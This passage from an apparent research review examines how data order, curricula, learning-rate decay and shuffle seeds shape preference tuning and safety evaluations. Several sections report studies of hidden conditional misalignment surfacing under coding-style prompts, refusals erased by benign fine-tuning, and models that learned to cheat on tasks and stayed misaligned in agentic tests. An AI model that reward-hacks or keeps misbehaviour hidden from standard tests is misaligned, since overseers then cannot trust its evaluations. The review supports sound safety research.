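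Pang and colleagues agree that DPO handles difficult pairs badly, but they change the loss for those pairs instead of discarding them. When two responses are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both. Their method, MixDPO, applies DPO to the easier pairs in order of difficulty, then ordinary SFT to the chosen responses from the difficult pairs. In UltraFeedback, 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs count as difficult. They report that MixDPO outperforms DPO on all the pairs, and that DPO alone works better with sorted pairs than with randomly ordered ones.

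MixDPO changes both the loss and the order, so its advantage can't be credited to either one alone. An SFT stage at the end might help regardless of which pairs it used. Running the same stage on randomly chosen pairs would show whether choosing them by difficulty matters.

The two teams also disagree less than it appears, because they measure difficulty differently. In the four-pair example, MixDPO would train on the refusal with DPO because it has the largest rating gap, while Selective DPO would drop it because it has the highest validation loss. Dropping such pairs is a serious risk in safety training. When few examples teach a rule, those examples will often have a high validation loss because the rest of the data doesn't support the rule. Pang and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing difficult pairs made DPO worse on tests of trustworthiness.

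Evidence from pre-training gives more support to ordering data. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took three curricula whose performance had peaked before the end of training and kept only the data each had used up to its peak. Models trained on that data in shuffled order beat those trained on all the data in random order, but models trained on it in the original curriculum order did better still. The comparison somewhat favours the curricula, because the researchers chose each stopping point where the ordered run performed best.

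### The clash with learning rate decay

An easy-to-hard curriculum puts the hard pairs last, when the learning rate is lowest. If the rate declines linearly to zero over one epoch, the first tenth of the pairs receives 19% of the total learning rate and the last tenth receives 1%. With a cosine schedule, the last tenth receives about 0.2%. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat model from the Chinese company Bilibili, trained with one epoch of DPO on over 100,000 pairs with a cosine schedule. If those pairs had been sorted from easy to hard, the hardest 10,000 would have changed the model very little.

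The same arithmetic suggests another explanation for the results of the two-dimensional curriculum, which used a warm-up followed by cosine decay. If one schedule covered all nine cells, the hardest cell received about 0.3% of the learning rate summed over training. Yet the curriculum's advantage over ordinary DPO was largest on test prompts from that cell, at 12.8 points, compared with 4.2 in the easiest. The model can hardly have learned this from the hard pairs themselves. A curriculum with a decaying learning rate comes close to dropping the hardest pairs, which would fit Gao and colleagues' results.

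In pre-training, where late data are usually the most valuable, the clash is simply a disadvantage. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens of web text, sorted from low to high quality. With a constant learning rate, sorted data gave a clearly lower loss on high-quality text than shuffled data. The advantage shrank as the learning rate decay became longer or deeper, and almost disappeared with standard schedules. This could explain why many earlier curriculum studies found little benefit. It also fits Bergsma and colleagues' finding that valuable data worked best when placed before a sharp drop in the learning rate.

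*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) found that changing the learning rate schedule can reverse which data order is best. In over 250 runs, the researchers continued pre-training with a fixed amount of mathematical text. When the learning rate declined throughout, mixing that text in earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end, but when the rate stayed constant, saving it for the end was best. Across 19 sets of runs, the lowest losses came from keeping the rate high after the mathematical text entered and lowering it only in the last 10% to 40% of the remaining steps.

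### Averaging checkpoints instead

Developers lower the learning rate at the end of training to reduce the noise that individual batches leave in the weights. Averaging several late checkpoints (saved copies of the model) also reduces this noise, because random movements in different directions partly cancel. The learning rate can then stay high while the model trains on the last examples. Luo, Sun and colleagues call this combination curriculum model averaging.

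Their default method takes six checkpoints and updates a running average with each new one:

new average = 0.2 × new checkpoint + 0.8 × old average.

The average starts at the oldest checkpoint, so the six weights from oldest to newest are 0.33, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13, 0.16 and 0.20. Equal weights worked about as well.

| Data order | Learning rate | Averaging | Mean benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
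| Shuffled | Constant, then decay | No | 50.56 |
| Sorted | Constant, then decay | No | 50.34 |
| Shuffled | Constant | Yes | 49.94 |
| Sorted | Constant | Yes | 50.95 |

Neither change helped alone, and together they gained only 0.39 points, which could be noise. When there was less high-quality data and all of it came late in training, the gain was 1.20 points. Decaying the learning rate less, to about a third of its peak, also helped, and the best results came from combining this with averaging.

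A larger test supports the method. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model in three ways from the same checkpoint. They estimate that the shuffled run would have needed 1.65 times as much training to match the curriculum with learning-rate decay, and 2.40 times as much to match the curriculum with a constant final rate and averaging. The averaged model also remained better at grade-school mathematics after both models had the same supervised fine-tuning.

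The remedy may not suit preference data, because a constant rate gives hard pairs more influence, which helps only if the model learns something useful from them. If Gao and colleagues are right that hard pairs harm the model, removing the decay could make an easy-to-hard curriculum worse. Running DPO with sorted, shuffled and reversed pairs, each with a constant and a decaying rate, would test this. If hard pairs are harmful, reversed order should do worst under decay, because the model would then take its largest steps on them.

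### Curricula against random shuffles

Tuning also affects the comparison. Gao and colleagues chose the learning rate using shuffled data and applied it to the other runs, which if anything favours shuffling. Luo, Sun and colleagues found that the best final learning rate for sorted data was about 100 times the best one for shuffled data. A fair comparison would therefore tune each order separately, with the same number of attempts.

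Some shuffles produce better models than others, so a curriculum that beats one shuffle may have been compared with a poor one. Curricula should be compared with the distribution of results across many shuffles, which takes more seeds than most of these studies used. The diagonal routes do best on this test, with gains several times the standard deviation across five seeds.

A fixed order may also reduce variation between seeds. In Kumar and colleagues' shuffled runs, the seed set both the data order and the adapters' starting values. When the data was sorted by difficulty, the seed did not affect the order. The spread across seeds was smaller with sorted data in seven of the nine comparisons. On Qwen, it fell from between 5.3 and 10.3 points to between 1.9 and 2.9. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of spread, but we would expect this pattern if shuffling had caused much of the variation.

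## Whether a lost preference is gone or only not showing

The curriculum studies, like most of the experiments before them, judge a finished model by its answers to ordinary test prompts. A preference that has disappeared from those answers may still be present in the weights. To say that a model has retained a preference can mean three different things:

- The preference is expressed if it shows in the model's ordinary behaviour.
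- It is recoverable if it returns under some particular prompt, or after much less training than a model would need to learn it from nothing.
- It is traceable if something inside the model still differs because of the earlier training, whether or not this ever affects an answer.

A model can fail one of these tests and pass another. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, a Llama 3.1 model stopped refusing most harmful requests after fine-tuning, but its refusals were easy to restore. The model had extra training on 256 safety examples and at first gave no unsafe answers on a benchmark of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless instructions raised the share of unsafe answers to 85.7%. Making every answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut this to 34.9% without any training, and fine-tuning on ten safety examples cut it to zero.

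A model with no safety training might also continue an answer that begins "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so comparing two versions of the model is more informative. The prefix removed 59% of the unsafe answers in the version trained on 256 safety examples and 96% in a version trained on 10,000, where the rate of unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. Fine-tuning had badly damaged refusal in both versions, but the amount of earlier safety training still affected how well the prefix worked.

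The preference was also traceable. The researchers decoded the model's internal state after each layer as if that layer were the last, a technique called the logit lens. The score for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and higher. They also copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's lead for refusal. Almost no computation follows the final layer, so copying its state is nearly the same as copying the answer, which makes this result less impressive than it sounds.

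### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) coined the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance without a loss of knowledge. They trained a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples in which it identifies as an absolutely obedient assistant, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals of harmful requests then raised the score to about 99%.

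In their main experiment, a model learned facts about 100,000 invented people in pre-training, then learned to answer questions about them. When it started learning about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. To find out whether the facts were still there, the researchers retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly 100% for copies taken during those first 150 steps and 96% for copies taken at the end. The retraining data didn't contain the tested answers, so the model must have kept them.

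Holding out half of the data works less well for refusals than for unrelated facts such as people's birthdays, because one refusal can teach a model to refuse many other requests. The ten refusals may therefore have taught a new habit instead of uncovering an old one. Pham and colleagues' results suggest that the old training helped, since a plain Llama 2 model only partly learned to refuse from 150 safety examples, although they mixed those examples into other training data.

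Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how a model could lose access to many facts at once. Their simplest model links a key, which stands for the subject of a fact, to an answer. Each key is

k = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × e,

where μ is common to all facts, e belongs to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, the errors on the new facts all push in a similar direction. The old keys also contain μ, so training moves the old facts' internal states the same way, at a speed proportional to α. Answers from the other part of the vocabulary then lose to the new ones, even though the differences between the old facts have barely changed.

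The same mechanism might hide refusals, though Palit and colleagues tested only facts. Suppose the logit for refusing exceeds the logit for complying by 2, 3 and 4 on three dangerous requests, and fine-tuning lowers all three leads by 5. The model now complies every time, but adding 5 to each lead would restore all three refusals. If fine-tuning had changed each lead by a different amount, no single correction would restore all three leads exactly.

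In this model, the shift can also reverse. Transformers normalise their internal states to a fixed size, so a large shared component reduces the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the large shared component hurts its predictions, so training shrinks it again. The old facts return although the model never sees them again, whereas the anticipatory recovery described earlier depended on repeating documents in a fixed order. However, changes specific to each fact continue to build up and cause a slower loss that doesn't reverse.

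Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on new facts and tracked its recall of facts it had already learned. Recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered and then declined slowly when the new facts were about invented people with random employers and cities. It never recovered during training when the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers. In that case, removing the strongest single direction from each weight matrix's update restored recall of most old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Most of the old facts were therefore still stored, even though further training alone didn't bring them back.

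### When hidden becomes gone

How long a suppressed behaviour stays recoverable depends on both the learning rate and the number of updates. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its grammar rules. The models soon stopped generating text that used the omitted rules, but they could still interpret such text until they had received orders of magnitude more training.

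Because Adam rescales its gradients, each update has a size of about η, the learning rate. In t steps, a weight moves about ηt if its updates keep the same direction, but only about η√t if their directions are random. Moving a distance d therefore takes about d/η steps in the first case and (d/η)² in the second. Luo and colleagues propose that updates in a consistent direction suppress the behaviour, while random updates slowly degrade the internal representation. Halving the learning rate should then double the time to suppression but quadruple the time to loss of the representation. Runs at three learning rates fitted both predictions.

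A similar pattern appeared in an eight-layer model trained on English and French, then on English alone. French disappeared from the model's output well before 100 steps, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after about 100. If the researchers brought French back before then, the model recovered it immediately. After that point, it relearned French much less readily.

This suggests that a short preference-tuning run with a low learning rate is more likely to hide an earlier preference than to erase it. The step counts don't apply to other models. Weight decay can make erasure happen sooner, while a penalty for moving away from the original weights can delay or prevent it.

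### What fast relearning proves

A model may relearn something quickly because it retained the material or simply because the material is easy to learn. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) separated these explanations using invented facts and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each fact, Zhou trained one copy of the model on the correct answer, another on the same names and answers but never the link between them, and a third on a wrong answer to the same question. Zhou then trained all the copies on the same stream of other facts before retraining them on the correct answer.

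After 100 steps of the other training, the copy that had once learned the answer relearned it faster, but Zhou estimates that this saved only about 18% of the updates needed to learn a fact from scratch. The copy that had learned a wrong answer had no advantage over the one that had never seen the link, so practice with the question alone doesn't explain the saving. Forgetting was only partial when retraining began, but the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for the different starting points.

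Safety studies report much larger recoveries, but without this kind of control. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned several models on 100 harmful examples, then trained them for ten epochs on a single refusal of a request to bypass system security checks. They had chosen that refusal from 256 candidates. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered.

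| Model | Original | After harmful training | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

All three models ended up refusing more than they had originally, so the single example must have done more than restore what the harmful training removed. We can't tell from these numbers how much of the final refusal rate was recovered and how much was new. A suitable control would be a model that never had safety training but is otherwise as similar as possible. If training on one refusal made that model equally safe, fast relearning would not be evidence of retention.

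Repair isn't always complete. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter Llama model whose refusal rate fell from 87.0% to 57.5% after training on medical consultations. Moving some of its weights partway back to their original values raised the rate to 72.0%, recovering about half of the loss. This method doesn't retrain the model on refusals, so the result doesn't show that the other half was gone.

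### A trace of when something was learned

A model can carry a record of its training order even when it has lost nothing. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model in six stages. Each stage taught facts about a different group of historical figures, with random aliases in place of their names. The researchers then looked for the order of the stages in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt.

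The researchers used linear probes to identify the stage in which the model had learned each alias. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and chooses one of two labels according to whether the total is above a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and test the probe on others. The probes distinguished aliases learned in the first stage from those learned in the last with over 90% accuracy, including aliases that were not used to fit the probes. With more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy was about 80%.

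The researchers then trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six groups shuffled together, which did not reward preserving the distinction. The probes' accuracy fell to about 63% for the random aliases and 60% for the natural ones, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers mixed the groups from the start, the probes did no better than guessing, so the signal came from the order of training.

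The probe detects when the model learned about an alias, not what it learned, and the model need not use that information in its answers, so this trace is not a retained preference. Suppose a model learned to answer medical questions cautiously, then legal questions bluntly, and now answers both bluntly. A probe might still identify medicine as the earlier topic, although the caution is gone. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model to report which of two stages an alias came from, with about 80% accuracy, but this shows only that a model can learn to use the trace.

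We can also infer little from this result about the shuffle within an epoch. When every alias appeared in both stages, with different questions in each, probes could identify the stage of a given question only about 60% of the time. That signal disappeared after mixed training. A preference pair in an ordinary shuffle is more like one of those questions than like a whole group of aliases.

### Misalignment that standard tests miss

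A trace of earlier training matters more when it can change behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which causes emergent misalignment. They then trained the models on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. They asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each from models trained with three seeds. They also repeated the questions with a system prompt to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure code data.

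After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high. If that figure pools all three seeds, it amounts to about ten answers out of 2,400. In the checkpoint examined in detail, the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. Still, GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave none. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the same pattern.

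The later training removed most of the hidden misalignment too. For GPT-4o trained only on insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier misalignment rates of 20% on ordinary prompts and 65% with coding cues. Mixing the two kinds of data was much less effective. When insecure code made up 20% of one shuffled dataset, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time on ordinary prompts but 22.3% with the coding prompt. For GPT-4.1, the rate with the coding prompt was 31.2%. The comparison with sequential training is rough, because the amounts of data may have differed, but it suggests that good examples suppress conditional behaviour better when they come last.

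This is a reason to be cautious about Kaczér and colleagues' interleaving results, because general questions with coding cues might have revealed more misalignment.

### Whether artificial data create the effect

One objection is that small, uniform datasets make hidden behaviour unusually easy to produce. Every example of insecure code has the same format, so a model can easily learn to misbehave only when it sees that format. A varied preference dataset may offer no such cue. The evidence on hidden knowledge also weakens as the data become more realistic. The old facts in OLMo 2 didn't recover by themselves when the new facts were about real products, and Luo and colleagues found separate timescales only in some cases when they fine-tuned existing Qwen coding models.

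Dubiński and colleagues call their set-up a toy setting, but they also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of a realistic reinforcement learning pipeline at Anthropic. Models in that study had learned to cheat on their tasks and had become misaligned more broadly. Later safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. This is strong evidence that the problem isn't confined to toy datasets. However, the study concerns whole stages of training, so it provides little evidence about whether a single preference pair can survive in hidden form.

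### Testing for more than ordinary behaviour

Testing with standard prompts can therefore overstate both forgetting and repair. A model that answers 85.7% of harmful requests seems to have lost its safety training, but ten examples may be enough to restore its refusals. Misalignment can also seem repaired when a model gives almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, even though a coding prompt can still elicit some. Two training orders could likewise produce models with equal average scores that respond differently to particular cues.

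To compare two data orders more fully, researchers would also test both models on prompts written in the style of each earlier dataset. They would then retrain both models, along with a control model that had skipped the stage being tested, on the same few examples. Developers who have the training data can easily write prompts in its style. Companies that fine-tune someone else's released model usually can't see that data, so they would have to guess which cues matter.

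## How much safety results vary with the shuffle seed

Comparisons of safety methods, like evaluations of curricula, need many random shuffles. A difference between two methods may come from order noise (the spread in results across random shuffles of the same data) rather than from the methods. Most studies can't isolate this noise because their seeds control more than data order.

### Separating order from other randomness

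Besides data order, a safety score can vary between runs for several reasons:

- Initialisation of LoRA adapters.
- Hardware, through small rounding differences on graphics processors.
- Sampling during training. Reinforcement learning trains on answers that the model generates partly at random.
- Sampling during testing. The same model may refuse a request once and comply the next time.
- Judging. Another model usually decides whether an answer counts as a refusal, and its verdicts can be wrong or inconsistent.

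If the sources are independent, their variances add up. For SFT or DPO with a consistent judge,

total variance = order + initialisation + hardware + (answer sampling) / k,

where k is the number of complete sets of answers that researchers collect from each model and average. Raising k shrinks only the last term. Reducing the others requires more training runs.

Sampling alone changes whether a model refuses or complies on many prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested unchanged models with five sampling seeds. At a temperature of 1, where a model samples tokens according to their probabilities, models switched between refusing and complying on 12% to 24% of prompts. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token, they still switched on 5% to 12%, probably because of hardware differences and inconsistent judging. For one Qwen model, inconsistent judging alone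 accounted for at least nine of 81 switches.

Chang and colleagues designed their study to remove most of these sources. They used the post-training recipe of Tülu 3, an open project, with two epochs of SFT followed by one epoch of DPO on 378,301 preference pairs. Training added no new weights and dropout was off, so the seed determined only the order of the examples and therefore which ones shared a batch. To measure hardware noise, they trained 12 models again with the same seeds but divided the SFT work differently among the processors. Each model and its repeat failed on almost exactly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.9999 after correction for answer sampling. Their refusal rates on seven sets of prompts differed by at most 2.2 points.

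The same researchers also measured order noise in DPO alone. They ran DPO on one SFT version of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with three seeds, then repeated the seed A run. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused. The researchers calculated the gaps before rounding.

| Prompt set | Seed A | Seed B | Seed C | Largest gap between seeds | Gap when repeating seed A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
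| HarmBench, plain requests | 64.6 | 61.6 | 62.8 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| HarmBench, jailbreaks | 55.6 | 49.9 | 50.9 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| WildJailbreak | 52.9 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 71.6 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| StrongREJECT | 91.2 | 88.3 | 89.9 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| OR-Bench-Hard, harmless requests | 37.3 | 29.7 | 30.9 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| XSTest, harmful and harmless | 40.5 | 38.2 | 37.2 | 3.3 | 0.2 |

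This is good evidence that order noise persists through a complete DPO run of nearly 3,000 updates and is much larger than hardware noise. The model trained with seed A refused most often on every set, including the harmless requests, so changing the order seems to have shifted how readily the model refuses in general. A researcher who looked only at harmful requests would call seed A safer and miss that it also made the model less helpful.

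### A nine-point range after ordinary fine-tuning

Safety scores can also vary when the training data have nothing to do with safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for two open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on general instructions from two public datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They used 14,624 examples from each dataset, with no safety-related questions. They trained each model on each dataset with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. They then gave each model the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench and defined its harmfulness score as the share it fulfilled.

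Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in all four combinations, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model's harmfulness ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

That range includes more than the effect of data order. Fraser and colleagues reshuffled the data for each run, but a new seed normally gives the adapters new starting values too. The models also answered at a temperature of 0.7, which adds random variation to the answers. With 440 requests and an average score of about 0.78, this sampling contributes a standard deviation of at most 2 points. Five results with that standard deviation would span 4.6 points on average, so sampling alone could produce about half the observed range. The nine-point range was also the widest in the study.

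Averaged over seeds, the fine-tuned Llama models were always more harmful at temperature 0.7 than at 0. But the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a team that had trained only one model might have concluded the opposite.

### Similar weak points but different overall rates

In their main experiment, Chang and colleagues started from 75 base models with one billion parameters each, three trained on each of 25 pre-training datasets. They gave every base model the same safety training in two different orders, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around safety training) 20 times at temperature 1, and they calculated how often it failed to refuse each prompt.

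They compared two models by correlating these rates across prompts. Sampling noise lowers this correlation, so they divided it by √(ρ_a × ρ_b), where ρ measures how well a model's results agree between two sets of samples. For example, a raw correlation of 0.930 between two models, each with a ρ of 0.945, becomes 0.984.

The table compares the effect of a new data order in post-training with the effect of a new pre-training run on the same data. A template is reusable wording that testers put around many different requests.

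| Measure | New order | New pre-training run |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of per-prompt rates | 0.984 | 0.811 |
| A prompt that works at least 90% of the time on one model also does so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% |
| The most effective of 91 templates stays the same | 67% | 27% |
| A lead of 10 to 20 points between two templates reverses | 2.2% | 25.3% |
| A lead of more than 20 points reverses | 0.05% | 8.9% |

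Despite the correlation of 0.984, order accounted for 19% of the variance in these same models' overall vulnerability, the average rate of non-refusal across all the jailbreak prompts. The pre-training data accounted for 49% and the pre-training run for 32%. These shares are uncertain, and the 95% interval for order runs from 11% to 37%.

The two results are compatible because a correlation does not measure changes in the average. Suppose a model fails to refuse three prompts 10%, 40% and 70% of the time, and training on the data in another order raises each rate by 5 points. The correlation between the two sets of rates is 1, but the average rate has risen from 40% to 45%. Smaller changes that differ from prompt to prompt also barely lower the correlation, because the model almost always complies with some prompts and almost never with others.

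The 19% is also a share of a fairly small total variation. Before correction for judging errors, one model's overall vulnerability typically lay 3.44 points from the average for its pre-training data. Splitting that variation between order and pre-training run according to their shares gives a standard deviation of about 2.1 points for order. Noise of that size would hardly affect a comparison between 20% and 60%, but it matters when two methods differ by 2 points.

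The judge counted far too many answers as non-refusals. It put average vulnerability at 52.8%, but a correction based on human labels lowered this to 27.8%. The correction hardly changed the variance shares, though it would roughly halve the noise measured in percentage points.

The 67% for templates reflects how easily a small change in scores can put a different template first when several are close, since each score is based on only 5 to 24 prompts. Large leads almost never reversed under a new order. The 75% figure is also sensitive to small changes. A prompt with a true success rate of 90% will succeed in at least 18 of 20 samples only about 68% of the time, so some prompts would fall below the threshold even if researchers retested the same model.

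These results come from small models and one post-training recipe, so they don't establish how much order noise to expect in a much larger model. But agreement between copies post-trained on the same data in different orders didn't depend much on model size within the narrow range from 150 million parameters (correlation 0.988) to 300 million (0.981).

### Values, biases and reinforcement learning

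Other studies suggest that the amount of seed noise depends on the training method. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans, mixed in 11 proportions. They measured how often a model gave the Democratic majority's answer, as a share of the questions on which it gave either party's majority answer. They used SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each relative to the others.

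The study used three seeds, and changing the seed changed the data order, the adapters' starting values and the GRPO sampling all at once. The table shows the typical standard deviation across seeds, in percentage points.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
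| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | 5.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO generally reduces sensitivity to the seed. The comparison with SFT alone supports this on all three models, but the DPO stage also used a learning rate 40 times lower, which could explain the difference. Ending with DPO didn't always keep the noise low, as the last row shows. GRPO used the same learning rate as DPO but was noisier on two of the models, which fits the researchers' suggestion that sampling during training adds noise.

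Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with three seeds that changed both the batch order and the adapters' starting values. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as answering a question differently when the same facts are reworded. The bias scores varied slightly more across seeds than scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. For some biases, the score was near zero with one seed and much higher with another.

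Averaging over the three seeds gave a better estimate of each model's biases. These averages correlated with the biases of the original, fully fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The researchers conclude that averaging largely preserves the original pattern, though correlations of this size leave much of it unexplained. Models had more similar biases when they shared a pre-trained model than when they shared instruction data. This agrees with the jailbreak study, where pre-training runs had a much larger effect.

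In refusal training, results can vary more between runs for harmless requests than for harmful ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two training seeds on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed by at most 2.3 points, but over-refusal on XSTest differed by up to 8.0. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) used three seeds and found that the success rate of harmful requests had a standard deviation of 1.3 points on a Mistral model and 2.5 points on a Llama model. These figures measure variation between whole training runs, so data order may account for only part of it.

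Training runs with similar overall scores can differ more on other measures, as two studies outside safety show. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two seeds of KTO, a relative of DPO, scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, but 35.0% and 41.5% on questions involving four events. *QLPO* (2026) reports GRPO runs whose accuracy averaged 68.7% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, while the average length of their answers varied by 12%. To detect such differences in safety results, researchers would need to report the spread for each type of harm as well as for the total.

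### How many seeds a comparison needs

Suppose two methods truly differ by Δ, and order noise has a standard deviation of σ in each. Sweeney gives the number of runs needed per method for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)².

The first two numbers in parentheses are the normal distribution values for the significance level and the 80% chance. The factor of 2 accounts for noise in both methods. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

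Sweeney measured realistic values by fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Llama model on two mixtures of mathematics and code, one split evenly and the other 70 to 30. Sweeney ran each mixture with 25 shuffle seeds at each learning rate, for 512 AdamW updates per run, and measured the loss on held-out text. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for the measured ratio of gap to noise.

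| Learning rate | Mean gap | Order noise | Ratio | Single-seed comparisons with the opposite sign | Seeds needed per mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | +0.00159 | 0.00111 | 1.43 | 16.5% | about 8 |
| 0.0001 | +0.00083 | 0.00168 | 0.49 | 33.0% | about 65 |
| 0.0002 | −0.00127 | 0.00422 | 0.30 | 43.7% | about 174 |

The variation caused by data order grew almost in proportion to the learning rate, as we would expect given that AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients. At the highest learning rate, comparing one run of each mixture was only slightly better than chance at identifying the better mixture.

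The seed counts in the last two rows are rough, because 25 seeds were too few to measure such small gaps precisely. The standard error of the mean gap is σ × √(2/25), or about 0.0012 at the highest learning rate, nearly as large as the gap itself. The mixtures' apparent reversal in rank could therefore be chance. Only the gap at the lowest learning rate is well established, at about five times its standard error.

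By the same formula, a safety study with order noise of 2.1 points, as in the 150 models, would need about 17 runs per method to detect a 2-point difference in overall vulnerability, and about three to detect a 5-point difference. Initialisation noise would raise those numbers. The formula also assumes that researchers know σ, and three runs give only a poor estimate of it. Some of the curriculum gains described earlier were only a few points and rested on three seeds.

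Using the same seeds for both methods can reduce the number of runs needed, because some of the random variation affects both equally. If the two methods' results have correlation r across seeds, the formula becomes 15.7 × (σ/Δ)² × (1 − r). *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared GRPO with a new method on mathematics, using three shared seeds. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the methods' standard deviations were 0.46 and 0.60 points, so the difference between independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.76. The actual gains were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.17. Three seeds are too few to estimate reliably how much pairing helps, but pairing requires no extra computation when both methods use the same examples. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compared SFT and DPO within each of five seeds and found a gain larger than its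 variation between seeds.

### Why a fixed seed isn't enough

Fixing the seed lets another team repeat a run and check for errors, but it doesn't show whether the conclusion depends on that seed. Suppose method A beats method B by 3 points at seed 42, but the two are equally good when averaged over many seeds. A second team that repeats both runs with seed 42 will find the same 3-point gap. Its result will look like independent confirmation, but the gap comes from the data order that both teams used.

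Using the same shuffle seed for two methods doesn't guarantee the same data order. If one method filters out some of the data, its shuffled list has a different length, and the examples the two methods share appear in different orders. The comparison then includes noise from data order.

Over a long enough run, fixing the seed may not make the model repeatable. Chang and colleagues pre-trained one base model twice more with its original seed, starting weights and data order. After safety training, the vulnerabilities of models from the original and repeated runs had a correlation of 0.844 with one another, compared with 0.814 for pre-training runs with different seeds. Tiny hardware differences had grown until the repeats differed almost as much as runs with different seeds. In a separate comparison, models that shared only the pre-training data order were no more alike than models that shared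 neither the order nor the starting weights. Post-training was much more repeatable, probably in part because it is shorter and starts from the same trained model.

### What this means for safety claims

A claim that one method is safer than another needs several training runs of each, with an estimate of uncertainty. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be more informative than one run each of five models. Repeated runs of one model show whether a difference between methods exceeds seed noise on that model, but finding out whether the difference holds for other models requires testing them too.

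Reporting only the best run also makes a method look safer than it is. With order noise of 2.1 points, the safest of five models that differ only in shuffle seed would score about 2.4 points better than average. A team that compares its own best seed with a single run of an older method could therefore report an improvement even if its method is no safer.

When an evaluation covers a single released model, order noise isn't an error in the score, because users will interact with that particular model. Repeated answers are enough to make the score more precise. But the result may not apply to the next model from the same recipe. If a developer retrains with another shuffle, the refusal rate may move by several points, and some prompts that used to fail may succeed. Developers should run the safety tests again after retraining, even if the data haven't changed.

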